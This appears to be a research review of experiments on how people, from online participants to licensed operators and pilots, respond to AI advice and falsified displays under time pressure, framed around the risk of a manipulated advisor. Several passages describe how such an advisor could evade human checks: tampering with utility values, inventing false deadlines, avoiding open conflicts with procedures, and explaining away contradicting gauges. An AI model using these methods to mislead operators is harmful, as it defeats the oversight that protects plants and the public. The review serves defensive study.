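The clearest rise in bad decisions under time pressure was among people with no professional training. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023), online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each alien came with symptoms and a set of logical rules that determined the answer. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers measured how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

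In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, either without a timer or with a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. People with the countdown could go over the 60 seconds, but the numbers turned red. Some people got no advice, some saw it together with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving a first answer, and some got a random mix of the three. The accuracy score in the table gives half marks for a second-best medicine.

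| When the advice appeared | Followed bad advice, no timer | Followed bad advice, timer | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | 66% | 51% |
| With the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
| After a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |
| Random mix | 50% | 44% | 73% | 73% |

When the advice came with the puzzle, the timer made people follow bad advice more often, by 18 percentage points. The smaller rise among people who answered first was inconclusive. Overall accuracy fell by only three points because most of the advice was good. People took 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76.

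However, half of the bad advice recommended a second-best medicine, which still treats the alien. A person in a hurry could check that it worked and not look for a better one. Some of the increase may therefore come from people settling for an adequate answer, which is less alarming than accepting a wrong one. Still, bad advice can pass a quick check this way. A manipulated advisor could recommend a switching action that relieves the overloaded line but weakens the grid somewhere else.

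An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found a much smaller effect. The timer went on and off every five minutes, and the rate for advice shown with the puzzle rose only from 51% to 56%, which was not statistically significant. People who had worked against the timer kept hurrying after it was gone, which made the comparison less clear. If such habits last longer than a few minutes, operators might carry them from a busy shift into a quiet one.

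### Faces and luggage

Two experiments on security screening found little or no increase in mistakes of this kind. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants said whether the two photos showed the same person, saw a simulated recognition system's verdict and gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its help improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds, so they relied on it more when they had less time to judge the faces themselves.

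When the system was wrong, accuracy fell at all three time limits, but participants did not accept significantly more of its errors under the tightest limit. The system made only two errors in each block of 26 pairs, so the test was not very sensitive. The photos had also disappeared by the time the verdict came, so participants could only weigh it against their memory, whereas an operator can usually still open another screen.

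In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to search an X-ray image of a bag for a gun or a knife. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time first indicated whether the bag contained a weapon. The shorter limit reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, by about the same amount with and without the aid, and there was no sign that it made participants depend on the aid more. Participants were slightly less accurate with the aid than without it.

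Rieger and colleagues contrast this with a series of experiments by Rice and co-workers, in which extreme time pressure did make people comply with automation more. They suggest that the time limits in those experiments may have been so short that participants had little choice. Rieger and colleagues' own aid also performed worse than the people it was supposed to help, so their participants had good reason not to rely on it. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes an experiment in which people sorted genuine reviews from spam. Whether they used the AI's advice better or worse depended on the combination of pressure and type of explanation.

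### Why the results differ

Difficulty explains part of the pattern, since people seem to lean on advice under time pressure when they can't do the task quickly themselves. Hua and colleagues first ran their experiment with an easier set of faces and found no statistically significant effects, probably because the participants hardly needed help. The luggage task was fairly easy too. Knowledge of the subject also matters. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and others on predicting students' performance, in which short time limits made it harder for people to move away from an AI's prediction, but people who knew the subject managed it better.

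Operators know their plant well, which should protect them in familiar upsets. It would protect them less when several things fail at once.

The effort of checking also matters. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) found that people in a simulated medical search task searched less of the image when they had less time, and also when they had an aid. Similarly, participants in the luggage experiment had to move a small window across each bag to see its contents, and they uncovered less of the weapon-free bags when the aid was on. This fits the verification rule, in which a check that takes more effort is worth making only if its expected benefit is larger. But the rule also suggests that time pressure and a trusted aid together should reduce checking especially sharply, and the luggage data show no such interaction.

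The effect of time pressure may depend most on whether it comes before or after the advice appears. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the time allowed in each phase separately. Participants first answered on their own, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Shortening the first phase had different effects in different tasks. Giving people more time for the final decision made them more likely to follow the AI. Changing an answer takes some thought, so people in a hurry tend to keep the one they have.

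Time pressure can thus protect people who have already made up their minds. This would explain why, in the puzzle experiment, the timer had its clearest effect on people who saw the advice at once and had no answer of their own to fall back on. But it cannot explain everything, because people using the luggage aid also saw its verdict first, and the pathologists in the second round saw the AI's figure together with the image, yet neither group made more of the relevant errors under time pressure.

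An AI advisor in a control room would often present its diagnosis along with the first alarms, before the crew has formed a view. Confirming the diagnosis might take several readings and a phone call, and nobody on the shift may have seen the fault before. All three explanations suggest that time pressure would do more harm in a control room than in most of these experiments. The size of the effect is unknown, because the 18-point rise comes from a single experiment with puzzles.

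### The case against high automation when time is short

Researchers do not appear to have varied the time limit in a cockpit or in a process-control microworld with wrong advice. The closest experiment is in Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants managed uncrewed vehicles, choosing one for each mission by accepting or rejecting an automated recommendation within either 25 or 12 seconds. With 12 seconds, they reported a higher workload and judged the recommendations less accurately. Showing more of the system's reasoning improved their accuracy but did not eliminate the effect of time pressure. Overall accuracy reflects both accepting bad recommendations and rejecting good ones, and only the first mistake would help an attacker.

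The concern predates these experiments. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, reviewed the evidence in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), using air traffic control and military command as her main examples. Engineers often describe automation on a ten-level scale. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At successively higher levels, it narrows the options, suggests one, or carries one out unless a person objects within a set time. At the highest level, it acts alone.

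Cummings accepts high levels of automation for rigid tasks in which failure is unlikely, but advises against them in time-critical work where conditions keep changing. No decision aid is perfectly reliable in such conditions, and Cummings argues that time pressure makes automation bias worse. Cummings also draws on Sarter and Schroeder's flight-simulator experiment, in which pilots received inaccurate advice about icing. To counter the bias, Cummings recommends letting the computer do the repetitive work while keeping the person active in the decision.

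The later experiments partly support this argument. Swaroop and colleagues found the predicted increase in bad decisions, and Tatasciore and Loft found poorer use of advice. In a missile-planning task, Boussemart, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues found that people used the automation more often under time pressure, but the way they solved the problem did not change significantly. The pathology and luggage studies did not find the predicted increase in bad decisions.

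Operators also have good reason to want a recommendation when time is short. In the puzzle experiment, the timer lowered accuracy by 15 points for people without advice and by only three for people with it. Taking the advisor away during an upset would prevent harm on the rare occasion when somebody has tampered with it, but would do harm every time its advice would have been good. Asking for the operator's own diagnosis first would be a compromise, but it takes time. In the puzzle experiment, people who answered before they saw the advice took 55 seconds under the timer, compared with 41 for those who saw it at once.

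In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers set the deadline. A manipulated advisor could also create time pressure, either by holding back a warning until a minute remained or by telling the operator that a line will trip in 60 seconds when it can safely carry the load for ten minutes. In the verification rule, the false deadline raises the operator's estimate of *c* without changing the harm a delay would actually cause. An operator who believed the deadline would have a sensible reason not to check the advice, and checking the deadline would itself take time.

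## Simulator studies of operators working with AI support

Participants in a simulated control room work with alarms, written procedures and a plant that keeps changing while they think, which makes it a more realistic place to test an AI advisor than a timed puzzle. But researchers have mostly used these simulators to find out whether an advisor helps, so they gave participants the best advice they could. They did not design the main studies to test wrong advice, and only one study included any, by accident. The studies therefore can't show how often operators would follow a manipulated advisor, but they do show where people look when the advice is good, how much they check it and what makes them stop using it.

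### Students in a formaldehyde plant

Researchers in Turin and Dublin ran a series of tests in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the full experiment, which had 92 volunteers in four equal groups. Two groups had paper procedures, one had on-screen procedures, and one had on-screen procedures plus an AI advisor.

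Comparing the two groups with screen procedures isolates the effect of the advisor. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, did this with 47 graduate students of chemical engineering. The students knew some process control but rated their familiarity with control rooms at only 2 out of 5. (The paper gives the group sizes as 23 without the advisor and 25 with it, which adds up to 48.)

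After an hour of training, each participant dealt with three faults, for 15 to 18 minutes each. Two faults threatened the methanol tank, where a loss of pressure can let in air and create a flammable mixture. In one, the automatic pressure control failed and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the other, the nitrogen supply failed and the participant had to switch to a slow backup and turn down a pump in the meantime. The hardest scenario began with a failed temperature controller. The manual remedy did not work and alarms multiplied, so the participant had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating until a field worker fixed the fault.

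The advisor combines two methods. A dynamic influence diagram, which is a network of probabilities built from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations, estimates which fault best explains the readings. It then scores every possible action by its expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*h* | *e*) × *U*(*a*, *h*)

Here *P*(*h* | *e*) is the probability of fault *h* given the readings *e*, *U*(*a*, *h*) is the value of action *a* if *h* is the real fault, and the sum runs over all faults. The advisor recommends the action with the highest score.

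Suppose there is an 80% chance that a pressure controller has failed and a 20% chance that a nitrogen valve has. Adjusting the flow by hand is worth 10 points if the controller has failed and 0 if the valve has. Switching to the backup is worth 6 points if the controller has failed and 8 if the valve has. The manual adjustment scores 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the backup scores 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4, so the advisor recommends the manual adjustment. If an attacker changed the 10 to a 7, the manual adjustment would score only 5.6 and the advisor would recommend the backup instead. The readings and the diagnosis would still be correct, so an operator who checked only those would find nothing wrong.

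A suggestion box on the screen shows the likely cause and the relevant step of the procedure, sometimes before the first alarm. If the step needs an exact setting, such as how far to open a valve, a second program, which learned by trial and error to keep the process close to its target values, proposes a number. The participant sees this number only if it lies within a range calculated by the influence diagram, and otherwise sees just the range. This is a sensible guard against an erratic program, but it would not protect against a bad number inside the range or tampering with the diagram.

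### Faster work and an unclear effect on awareness

Participants with the advisor reacted sooner, brought the plant back to normal faster and followed the operating instructions more accurately. They also had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were about the same in both groups. Abbas and colleagues report significance tests only for correlations between measures, so it is unclear which differences between the groups could be due to chance.

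Some physical evidence suggests that the work was easier with the advisor. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) analysed 41 participants and found significantly smaller pupils in those with the advisor, which usually indicates less mental effort. Their pupils averaged about 3.3 millimetres, compared with 3.5 to 3.6 for the others. However, pupils also respond to brightness, and the two groups were looking at different parts of the screen. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly.

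Abbas and colleagues say in their abstract and conclusion that situation awareness rose with the advisor, but they report in their results that it fell. The results section is more reliable because it gives the actual scores, although the way the team measured awareness leaves some doubt about them.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, list the questions that observers asked during the simulation. Participants without the advisor were asked which alarm they would verify first and why it had gone off. The questions for participants with the advisor included what its suggestion was about and whether it was clear. Participants could answer those two questions just by reading the suggestion box, so if the advisor had been manipulated, they could have repeated its false diagnosis and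 seemed well informed.

### The warning about over-reliance

Abbas and colleagues warn that people may rely on the AI advisor so much that safety suffers. In their eye-tracking data, participants with the advisor looked at its suggestions more than at the written procedure during a critical alarm. This is a reason for concern but does not prove over-reliance, since relying on good advice is sensible.

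The researchers assumed that the recommended settings were optimal and counted any departure from them as an error by the participant. The most obedient participant therefore gets the best score on this measure. If someone had tampered with the settings, the participants who did the most damage by following them would have received the best scores. A separate accuracy score compared each action with the operating manual.

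A comparison of two participants shows how this could discourage checking. The one who used the advisor together with the written procedures took longer to recover the plant, and had more severe consequences, than the one who relied on the advisor and its exact settings. Two people are too few to prove much, but this is the result one would expect when the advice is reliable. A company that trained its operators on such results might teach them not to check the advice.

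Experience may also affect whether operators follow the advisor. Among the participants whom Abbas and colleagues examined individually, those who knew the industry better tended to prefer the written procedures, while those with the least experience followed the advisor and ignored the procedures. The researchers recommend the system particularly for junior operators, who would probably find it hardest to recognise bad advice.

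The advisor was harder to follow in the reactor scenario because the recommended settings swung up and down, and participants had to keep adjusting the controls while they dealt with other alarms. Their accuracy fell and their workload rose. Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the system act by itself in such cases or leaving the work to the operator.

They also trained a model on the plant's logs that predicted, with 95.8% accuracy, when a participant would fail in this scenario. A future version could use such predictions to ask the operator for permission to take over. The operator would then have to judge a very consequential request just when the system had predicted that they were likely to fail.

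### When participants ignored the advisor

Many participants hardly used the advisor. According to Amazu and colleagues, they preferred the on-screen procedures, and some used the AI only when they had too little time to work through the procedures properly. This pattern would be worrying if the advisor were manipulated, because people would be relying on it when they were least able to check it.

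Other participants tried to follow both the advisor and the procedures. When the two seemed to conflict, they stopped using the advisor. They did not simply defer to the AI, which is encouraging, but the conflicts were not real, so they were giving up good advice. A manipulated advisor could also avoid an open conflict by agreeing with the procedure and misleading people only where the procedure was vague. In this experiment, for instance, some procedures did not state how long to wait after an action.

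Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators rely on their own judgement first and open the AI's suggestions only if they can't resolve the problem. This resembles the puzzle experiment in which people answered before they saw the advice, but no group in the formaldehyde plant study worked this way. Operators who ask for advice only when they are stuck would have no diagnosis of their own to compare it with.

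Instructions alone may not be enough to focus attention during an upset. In the reactor scenario, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but all of them also dealt with other alarms.

### Grid operators with several plans to choose from

Viebahn and colleagues argue that letting operators choose between plans in TenneT's GridOptions tool uses their expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. All eight users took part in the evaluation sessions in the real control room.

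Each operator worked through 11 small tasks. Four of the eight operators needed no help, the other four asked for some, and nobody failed. Three then used the tool freely on larger tasks while the researchers recorded them. These three reported a workload of 0 on a scale of 0 to 100 and rated the tool's usability 92 out of 100, but the researchers had chosen two of them because they did well on the small tasks. All eight operators completed a trust questionnaire, and their average score was 69.

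The scores show that operators can use GridOptions without much trouble. The sessions included no poor plans, so they didn't test whether a choice of plans prevents over-reliance. Viebahn and colleagues propose testing this next, and add that a more stressful situation might give different results.

In the recordings, operators looked for overloaded lines, compared the plans and examined how heavily each would load the grid. They were then supposed to open a drawing of the substation to see the exact switching actions, but sometimes they skipped this step because they already knew the actions. Skipping it saves time, but an operator working from memory would not notice if the actions behind a familiar plan had changed.

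A choice of plans also helps only if at least one is good and the information used to compare them is accurate. The operators compared the plans using tables in the same tool, so the tables were not an independent check on the plans. An attacker could remove the best plan and understate the overloads the others would cause, so that even a careful comparison might lead to a bad choice.

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) reports that TenneT's operators have to cross-check many separate systems by hand. The company's long-term vision, Hypervision, would combine these systems in one AI-supported interface, potentially the only one operators use. That would relieve them of tedious work, but it could also remove separate sources they now use to catch errors.

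### A method for testing poor advice

In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) describe a pilot test of ACAT at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. ACAT is an early prototype that recommends how to keep a power grid within its limits if a line or transformer fails. The only participant, an engineer with control-room experience, solved seven problems with ACAT and the same seven without it, never seeing the same problem twice in one day. The study's method is more useful than its results, which come from one person and so are little evidence about operators in general.

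Participants could test a solution on a study copy of the grid before applying it to a second simulation representing the live grid. The researchers logged the actions on both and scored how much each solution changed the grid and how far it left equipment outside its limits. They also measured heart rate variability, as a sign of mental effort, and asked about trust after every problem.

With two logs, researchers can see whether a successful check leads to the right action. In one problem, the participant found a solution that removed every violation on the study copy, but then left out a switching step on the live grid, believing it was unnecessary, and some violations remained. A log of the check alone would not have shown these remaining violations.

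ACAT too often recommended load shedding (cutting off customers), which operators treat as a last resort. The participant solved every problem without shedding load. A companion paper, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), reports that the participant often disregarded ACAT and trusted the procedures and personal experience more. But any experienced operator would question a recommendation to shed load, so this is weak evidence of how operators would respond to less conspicuous errors.

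The team planned a larger study with several engineers but does not appear to have published results by late 2026. The laboratory's recent work with operators concerns training, according to the April slides *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026). One measure from this work would suit an experiment with manipulated advice. Researchers log which displays an operator opens after an event and compare them with an ideal list. The score is the number of correct displays opened divided by the total of correct, unnecessary and missed ones. An operator who opens four of five ideal displays and one unnecessary one scores 4 / (4 + 1 + 1), or 67%.

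In a test of bad advice, the ideal list would include the display that contradicts the advisor. Researchers would still have to find out what the operator noticed there, because the students in the space-capsule experiments sometimes opened the right readings but missed the contradiction.

### Do licensed crews show the laboratory effect?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning dispute that the lumberjack effect, a central laboratory finding about automation, applies to licensed crews. When automation takes over more of a task, people perform better and have less work while it functions, but they do worse when it fails. The effect gets its name from the idea that taller trees fall harder. The usual explanation is that people are less involved in the task and lose situation awareness.

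Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey found this pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, but they had few data on real operators in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning criticise this gap, and in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* they question whether the available data can guide the design of complex workplaces. Their doubts grew out of simulator research. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they list seven studies from 1997 to 2004, six of them at HAMMLAB, the simulator laboratory of the Halden Reactor Project in Norway.

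Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scope simulator, a replica of a whole control room driven by a detailed plant model. Eight crews tested a nuclear plant's pressure-relief system by hand and with three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at dealing with a valve that failed to close during the tests, and their measured situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

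Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect, which concerns failures of the support system itself. Three of the four wrote the meta-analysis, so they are defending their own work, but their main objection is strong. The valve failed while the procedure system kept working. A working support system should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so there is little reason to expect more support to do harm.

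The procedure system did not give the crews wrong advice, so the experiment can't show whether they would have followed manipulated advice.

The measure of situation awareness can also be criticized because it tested whether the crews knew which plant parameters were important, and experts could know much of that from training. Wickens and colleagues point out that a person can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. An operator needs to know the valve's actual position to catch an advisor that misreports it.

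Eight crews may also be too few to reveal a difference. In a simple comparison where each crew works in two conditions, a standard test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average change were at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews, which is a large effect. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether automation improves normal work but worsens performance when something fails.

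The crews' own ratings fit the lumberjack model better, since crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems when they had more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered, but Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserve more. The ratings are weak evidence for either side, because people's impressions of how they work with automation can differ from what they do.

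Jamieson and Skraaning are right that results from students don't automatically apply to trained crews who know their plant. But their experiment doesn't show that such crews are immune, because it is too small and tests the wrong kind of failure. Wickens and colleagues conclude only that the question remains open for real work settings, and the evidence supports that.

Skraaning and Jamieson later examined what counts as an automation failure. Slides by the Halden Project (2024) list failures such as missing or lost functions, automation that switches on or off unexpectedly, and a poor division of work between people and machines. A manipulated advisor could have none of these failures and run normally, yet still recommend the wrong action.

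Wickens and colleagues give examples of failures that would properly test the lumberjack effect, such as the procedure system suggesting a wrong step or failing to alert the crew to a critical state of the pressure-relief system. Simulating these failures with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator would also be a good test of how operators respond to a compromised advisor when the attacker has not tampered with the plant's instruments.

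## Simulator studies with falsified displays

Other researchers have falsified the instruments instead of using an AI advisor. Most of their participants were licensed operators or professional pilots. The studies are small, and most concern false readings rather than false advice.

### One crew in a nuclear simulator

The most realistic study used a full-scope simulator of a pressurised water reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, recruited two licensed operators, one to act as supervisor and the other to work at the panels. The two had 60 years of experience between them and completed ten scenarios over three days, according to slides of the same title (Adams, 2019).

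The results come from six simulated loss-of-coolant accidents, in which water escapes from the reactor's cooling circuit and the core can melt if the water isn't replaced. In three scenarios, reactor water leaked into a neighbouring system not built for such high pressure. In the other three, a relief valve stuck open. The crew faced each type of accident once with correct displays, as a baseline, and twice with some displays falsely showing normal values. Unrelated malfunctions between these scenarios made it harder for the crew to guess what was coming.

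When Adams and colleagues showed the crew false displays, the plant stayed safe, with enough core cooling every time. Neither workload nor self-rated performance differed significantly from the baseline. The team had expected safety and self-rated performance to fall and workload to rise.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Enhancing Power Plant Safety through Coupling Plant Simulators to Cyber Digital Architecture* (2018) gives a second aim of the project, to find out whether operators recognise that the indicators are wrong. This crew partly did. When they talked through their decisions after each scenario, still without knowing that the displays were falsified, they mentioned odd indicators in a few scenarios and joked about one that "it could be a cyber-attack". They didn't pursue the idea, explaining that their job was to follow the procedures and make the plant safe, and that diagnosis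 comes later.

The habit of working through the procedure probably helps a crew against a false reading, because they don't have to know why the reading is odd. It also means they may not ask whether somebody is deceiving them until the emergency is over.

The study is weak evidence that crews in general can cope with false displays. Only one crew took part, so the comparisons of workload and performance rest on two people's questionnaires, which could easily miss a large effect. According to the simulator logs, the plant's automatic protection also sometimes acted before the operators did, so the safe outcomes don't show what the crew would have achieved without it.

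The crew also changed strategy partway through. On the first day they tried to diagnose each fault, but later they followed the procedures, which they considered more realistic. All the baseline scenarios took place on the first day, while the crew were still learning to use the simulator, and all the falsified ones came after they had settled into a routine, so practice could have hidden any harm from the false displays. In the leak scenarios, the crew rated their workload higher in the baseline, probably because they had trouble finding the right panels.

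The task was harder than in a real plant in some ways, because the crew had two people instead of about five and no field worker to call for independent information. Other features of the experiment may have made it easier. Adams and colleagues recommend changing future recruitment material so that operators have no preconceptions about the purpose, which suggests that this crew may have had some. The relief-valve scenario was also based on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and one of the falsified scenarios reminded the operators of it. The operators at Three Mile Island did not understand that they were losing coolant, despite alarms and warning indications (Hall, Joe and Miyake, 2023). Today's operators have learned about that accident, so an unfamiliar one would be a harder test.

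Eye tracking showed that the operators looked near the false displays, but not what they noticed there. Adams proposed that future studies try to mislead operators into choosing the wrong procedure. That would be closer to bad advice, because a crew can carry out every step of the wrong procedure correctly and still harm the plant.

Stuxnet is the best-known real case of falsified displays. This computer worm, discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz while the control-room displays showed normal operation. Adams and colleagues consider the false displays crucial to the attack, since operators who see nothing wrong have no reason to intervene. Control Global's *Identifying control system cyber incidents requires expertise not readily available* adds that a sophisticated attacker can make an attack look like an equipment malfunction. Staff who find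 a broken machine may then look for a mechanical defect and leave the false displays in place. Stuxnet shows that such a deception can work, but a single case can't show how often operators would notice one.

### Noticing a fault without suspecting an attack

In a pilot study at Halden, an operator of a simulated nuclear plant saw a pressure reading that had frozen while the real pressure was changing. Nystad (2020), in *Humans in incident response*, reports that the operator noticed the problem because they knew how the reactor normally behaves. Existing safety procedures were enough to bring the plant to a safe state. But the operator did not suspect an attack, and began to doubt other information as well after hearing that there might be one. Such doubt is sensible if the attacker has changed several readings, but it can lead the operator to disregard accurate information if only one is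 false.

The security centre's part in these simulations followed a script (Simensen, Toppe and Jørgensen, 2023, *Lessons learned from performing cyber-security research on critical infrastructures*). The study therefore could not test whether real security staff would have warned the operator in time.

Air traffic controllers were also slow to suspect an attack. *Investigating operative cybersecurity awareness in air traffic control* (Nystad, Simensen and Raspotnig, 2021) describes an online table-top exercise with five licensed controllers from Avinor, the Norwegian airport and air traffic company. The controllers saw a series of still radar pictures and could question people playing the pilots.

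The radar pictures became stranger with each scenario. After a normal warm-up, the display showed inaccurate data for one aircraft, and a radar failed in an unrelated sector. In the third scenario, the altitude labels of three aircraft were clearly wrong. In the fourth, aircraft jumped back to earlier positions, one appeared twice, and finally a message from the intruders appeared on the radar picture. *The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023) reports that the controllers did not suspect an attack until the last scenario. Their workload rose during the exercise, and they lost trust in the systems and some of their overview of the traffic. Once they suspected an attack, they understood that somebody meant harm and tried to enable the aircraft to land on their own.

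Nystad thinks the controllers suspected an attack so late because they had never experienced one. The eight Swedish controllers in a study by Hagl and colleagues had no specific training for attacks either. The design of the exercise may also have contributed to the late suspicion, because everyone saw mild oddities before blatant ones, and still pictures hide the jerky movements that might reveal a false aircraft.

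*Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that helps explain why people can notice a problem but miss the attack. In this model, a person first notices that something doesn't match their expectations. They then think of possible explanations, test each one, and combine those that survive into an overall judgement. Someone who never thinks of an attack can't conclude that there is one, however carefully they test the other explanations. This seems to be what happened to the Halden operator and, for most of the exercise, to the controllers.

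Nystad reports a simulator study in which eight nuclear operators, working individually, went through four scenarios with faults that could have been either technical or caused by an attack. Before the last two scenarios, they were warned about a possible cyber incident. The warning made no significant difference to their workload, confidence or understanding of the situation. Three operators raised the possibility of an attack, four times in total and always after the warning, including once about a pump that failed to start. The warning may have prompted the idea, but because the faults were deliberately ambiguous, the study can't show whether it made the operators better at recognising real attacks.

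In interviews with Nystad, 20 operators and managers from four crews in the United States and Sweden gave answers consistent with what the Sandia crew said. They said they would investigate any abnormal indication, follow their existing procedures and bring the plant to a safe state. They would diagnose the cause later, partly because an attack is difficult to distinguish from a technical failure. They had no operator-level procedures for cyberattacks.

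*Cyberattack Scenarios for the Rancor Microworld Simulator* (Makrakis, 2022) announced that the University of Idaho and Idaho National Laboratory planned to test, in autumn 2022, whether operators can tell ordinary faults from attacks. Rancor is a simplified nuclear plant simulator that non-experts can operate. Participants would have computerised procedures and a "Detection Engine", a tool to help them spot attacks, and the researchers would examine how they used both during recovery. The team does not appear to have published any results by late 2026, so it remains unknown how well operators can tell the two apart.

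### Pilots with a false navigation reading

Studies of pilots provide larger numbers. Gontar and colleagues asked pilots to fly an approach to Munich by hand in a simulator. For half of them, a navigation needle swung round as if the aircraft had passed a radio beacon that was still eight nautical miles away. The pilots should have continued and turned later. Each pilot flew the approach once without a warning and once after the air traffic controller said the aircraft might be under cyberattack. The table shows how many of the 21 pilots in the analysis turned too early.

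| Navigation reading | No warning | Warning of a possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| False | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Among pilots who were not warned, the difference between six in ten and none in eleven is hard to explain by chance. Inexperience doesn't explain it either, since the pilots who saw the false reading averaged about six times as many flight hours as the others. Experience may even increase trust in navigation systems. Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) surveyed 30 student pilots for *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* and found that the most advanced were the most confident in GPS, although the difference was not quite statistically significant.

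Gontar and colleagues chose a problem that they expected about half of the pilots to fail, so the 60% figure does not estimate how often pilots would fail in a real attack.

The false reading also drew pilots' attention away from flying the aircraft. In the 25 seconds after it appeared, pilots without a warning spent 35% of their viewing time on the basic flight instruments, compared with 60% for pilots whose readings were correct. They rated their workload at 49 out of 100, compared with 24. A control-room operator trying to make sense of one contradictory reading could similarly lose track of the rest of the plant.

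The warning seemed to help pilots when it was true and hurt them when it was false. With the warning, early turns fell from six to three among pilots with the false reading and rose from none to three among the others, but these numbers are too small to establish either effect. False warnings did have a drawback, because pilots who received them spent significantly less time looking at the basic flight instruments.

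### Pilots with false commands

An aircraft's collision-avoidance system comes closer to an AI advisor because it gives the pilot instructions. If another aircraft gets too close, the system issues an order to climb or descend, and the pilot must respond within seconds. In *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020), 30 airline pilots flew a simulated trip during which the system repeatedly reacted to aircraft that did not exist.

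All but one of the pilots followed the commands as long as they left the system in its normal mode. On average, they followed more than four commands before reducing the system's alert level. By the end of the flight, 15 had set it to report traffic without giving commands, and another 11 had switched it to standby, which turns off its protection altogether. Most pilots recognised that the other aircraft were not real, partly because air traffic control could not see them. Three who left the system in its normal mode also thought the alerts were false, but felt it was too risky to turn off the commands.

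This near-total compliance isn't comparable with the follow rates in the laboratory experiments, because pilots must obey these commands. The rule makes sense for a reliable system, since a pilot who stops to check a real warning could die, but it leaves the pilot almost no chance to reject a false one. A control room that required operators to act immediately on an AI advisor's urgent recommendations would have the same weakness, even if a person still had to take each action.

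Pilots had more discretion over a false terrain alarm just before landing. Twenty of the 30 broke off their first approach and ten landed. Seven of those ten had recognised that the alarm was false, and five felt able to ignore it because the weather was good. On the second approach, only one of the 20 broke off again. The others landed despite the alarm or had switched the system off.

In the last scenario, the landing system guided the pilots along a path that was too high, and no alarm sounded. Every pilot eventually noticed. Twenty-six broke off the approach, and four corrected the path by eye and landed. But many said everything had seemed fine at first. Those who broke off did so at an average height of 930 feet, little more than a minute before touchdown. The problem became clearer when the pilots could see the lights beside the runway, which show whether an aircraft is at the right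 angle. These lights worked independently of the landing system, but in fog the pilots would have seen them later.

All the pilots handled the false information without a major incident, but some gave up useful protection to do so. Twelve switched off the terrain alarm, and none of them would have trusted it later in the flight. An attacker could therefore use obvious false alarms to get people to disable a safety system.

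The pilots also knew the study was about cybersecurity, which probably made them suspicious sooner than they would be on an ordinary flight. But each flew with generic controls and without a second pilot, who might have helped with the checks, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by the set-up.

### False readings and false advice

Researchers do not appear to have compared false readings with false advice directly, so any comparison is an inference. The main difference is probably that false advice can include an explanation. The Halden operator noticed the frozen pressure reading because it didn't fit the reactor's behaviour, and the pilots noticed the false landing path when the runway lights contradicted it. If a gauge contradicted an AI advisor, the advisor could tell the operator that the gauge was faulty.

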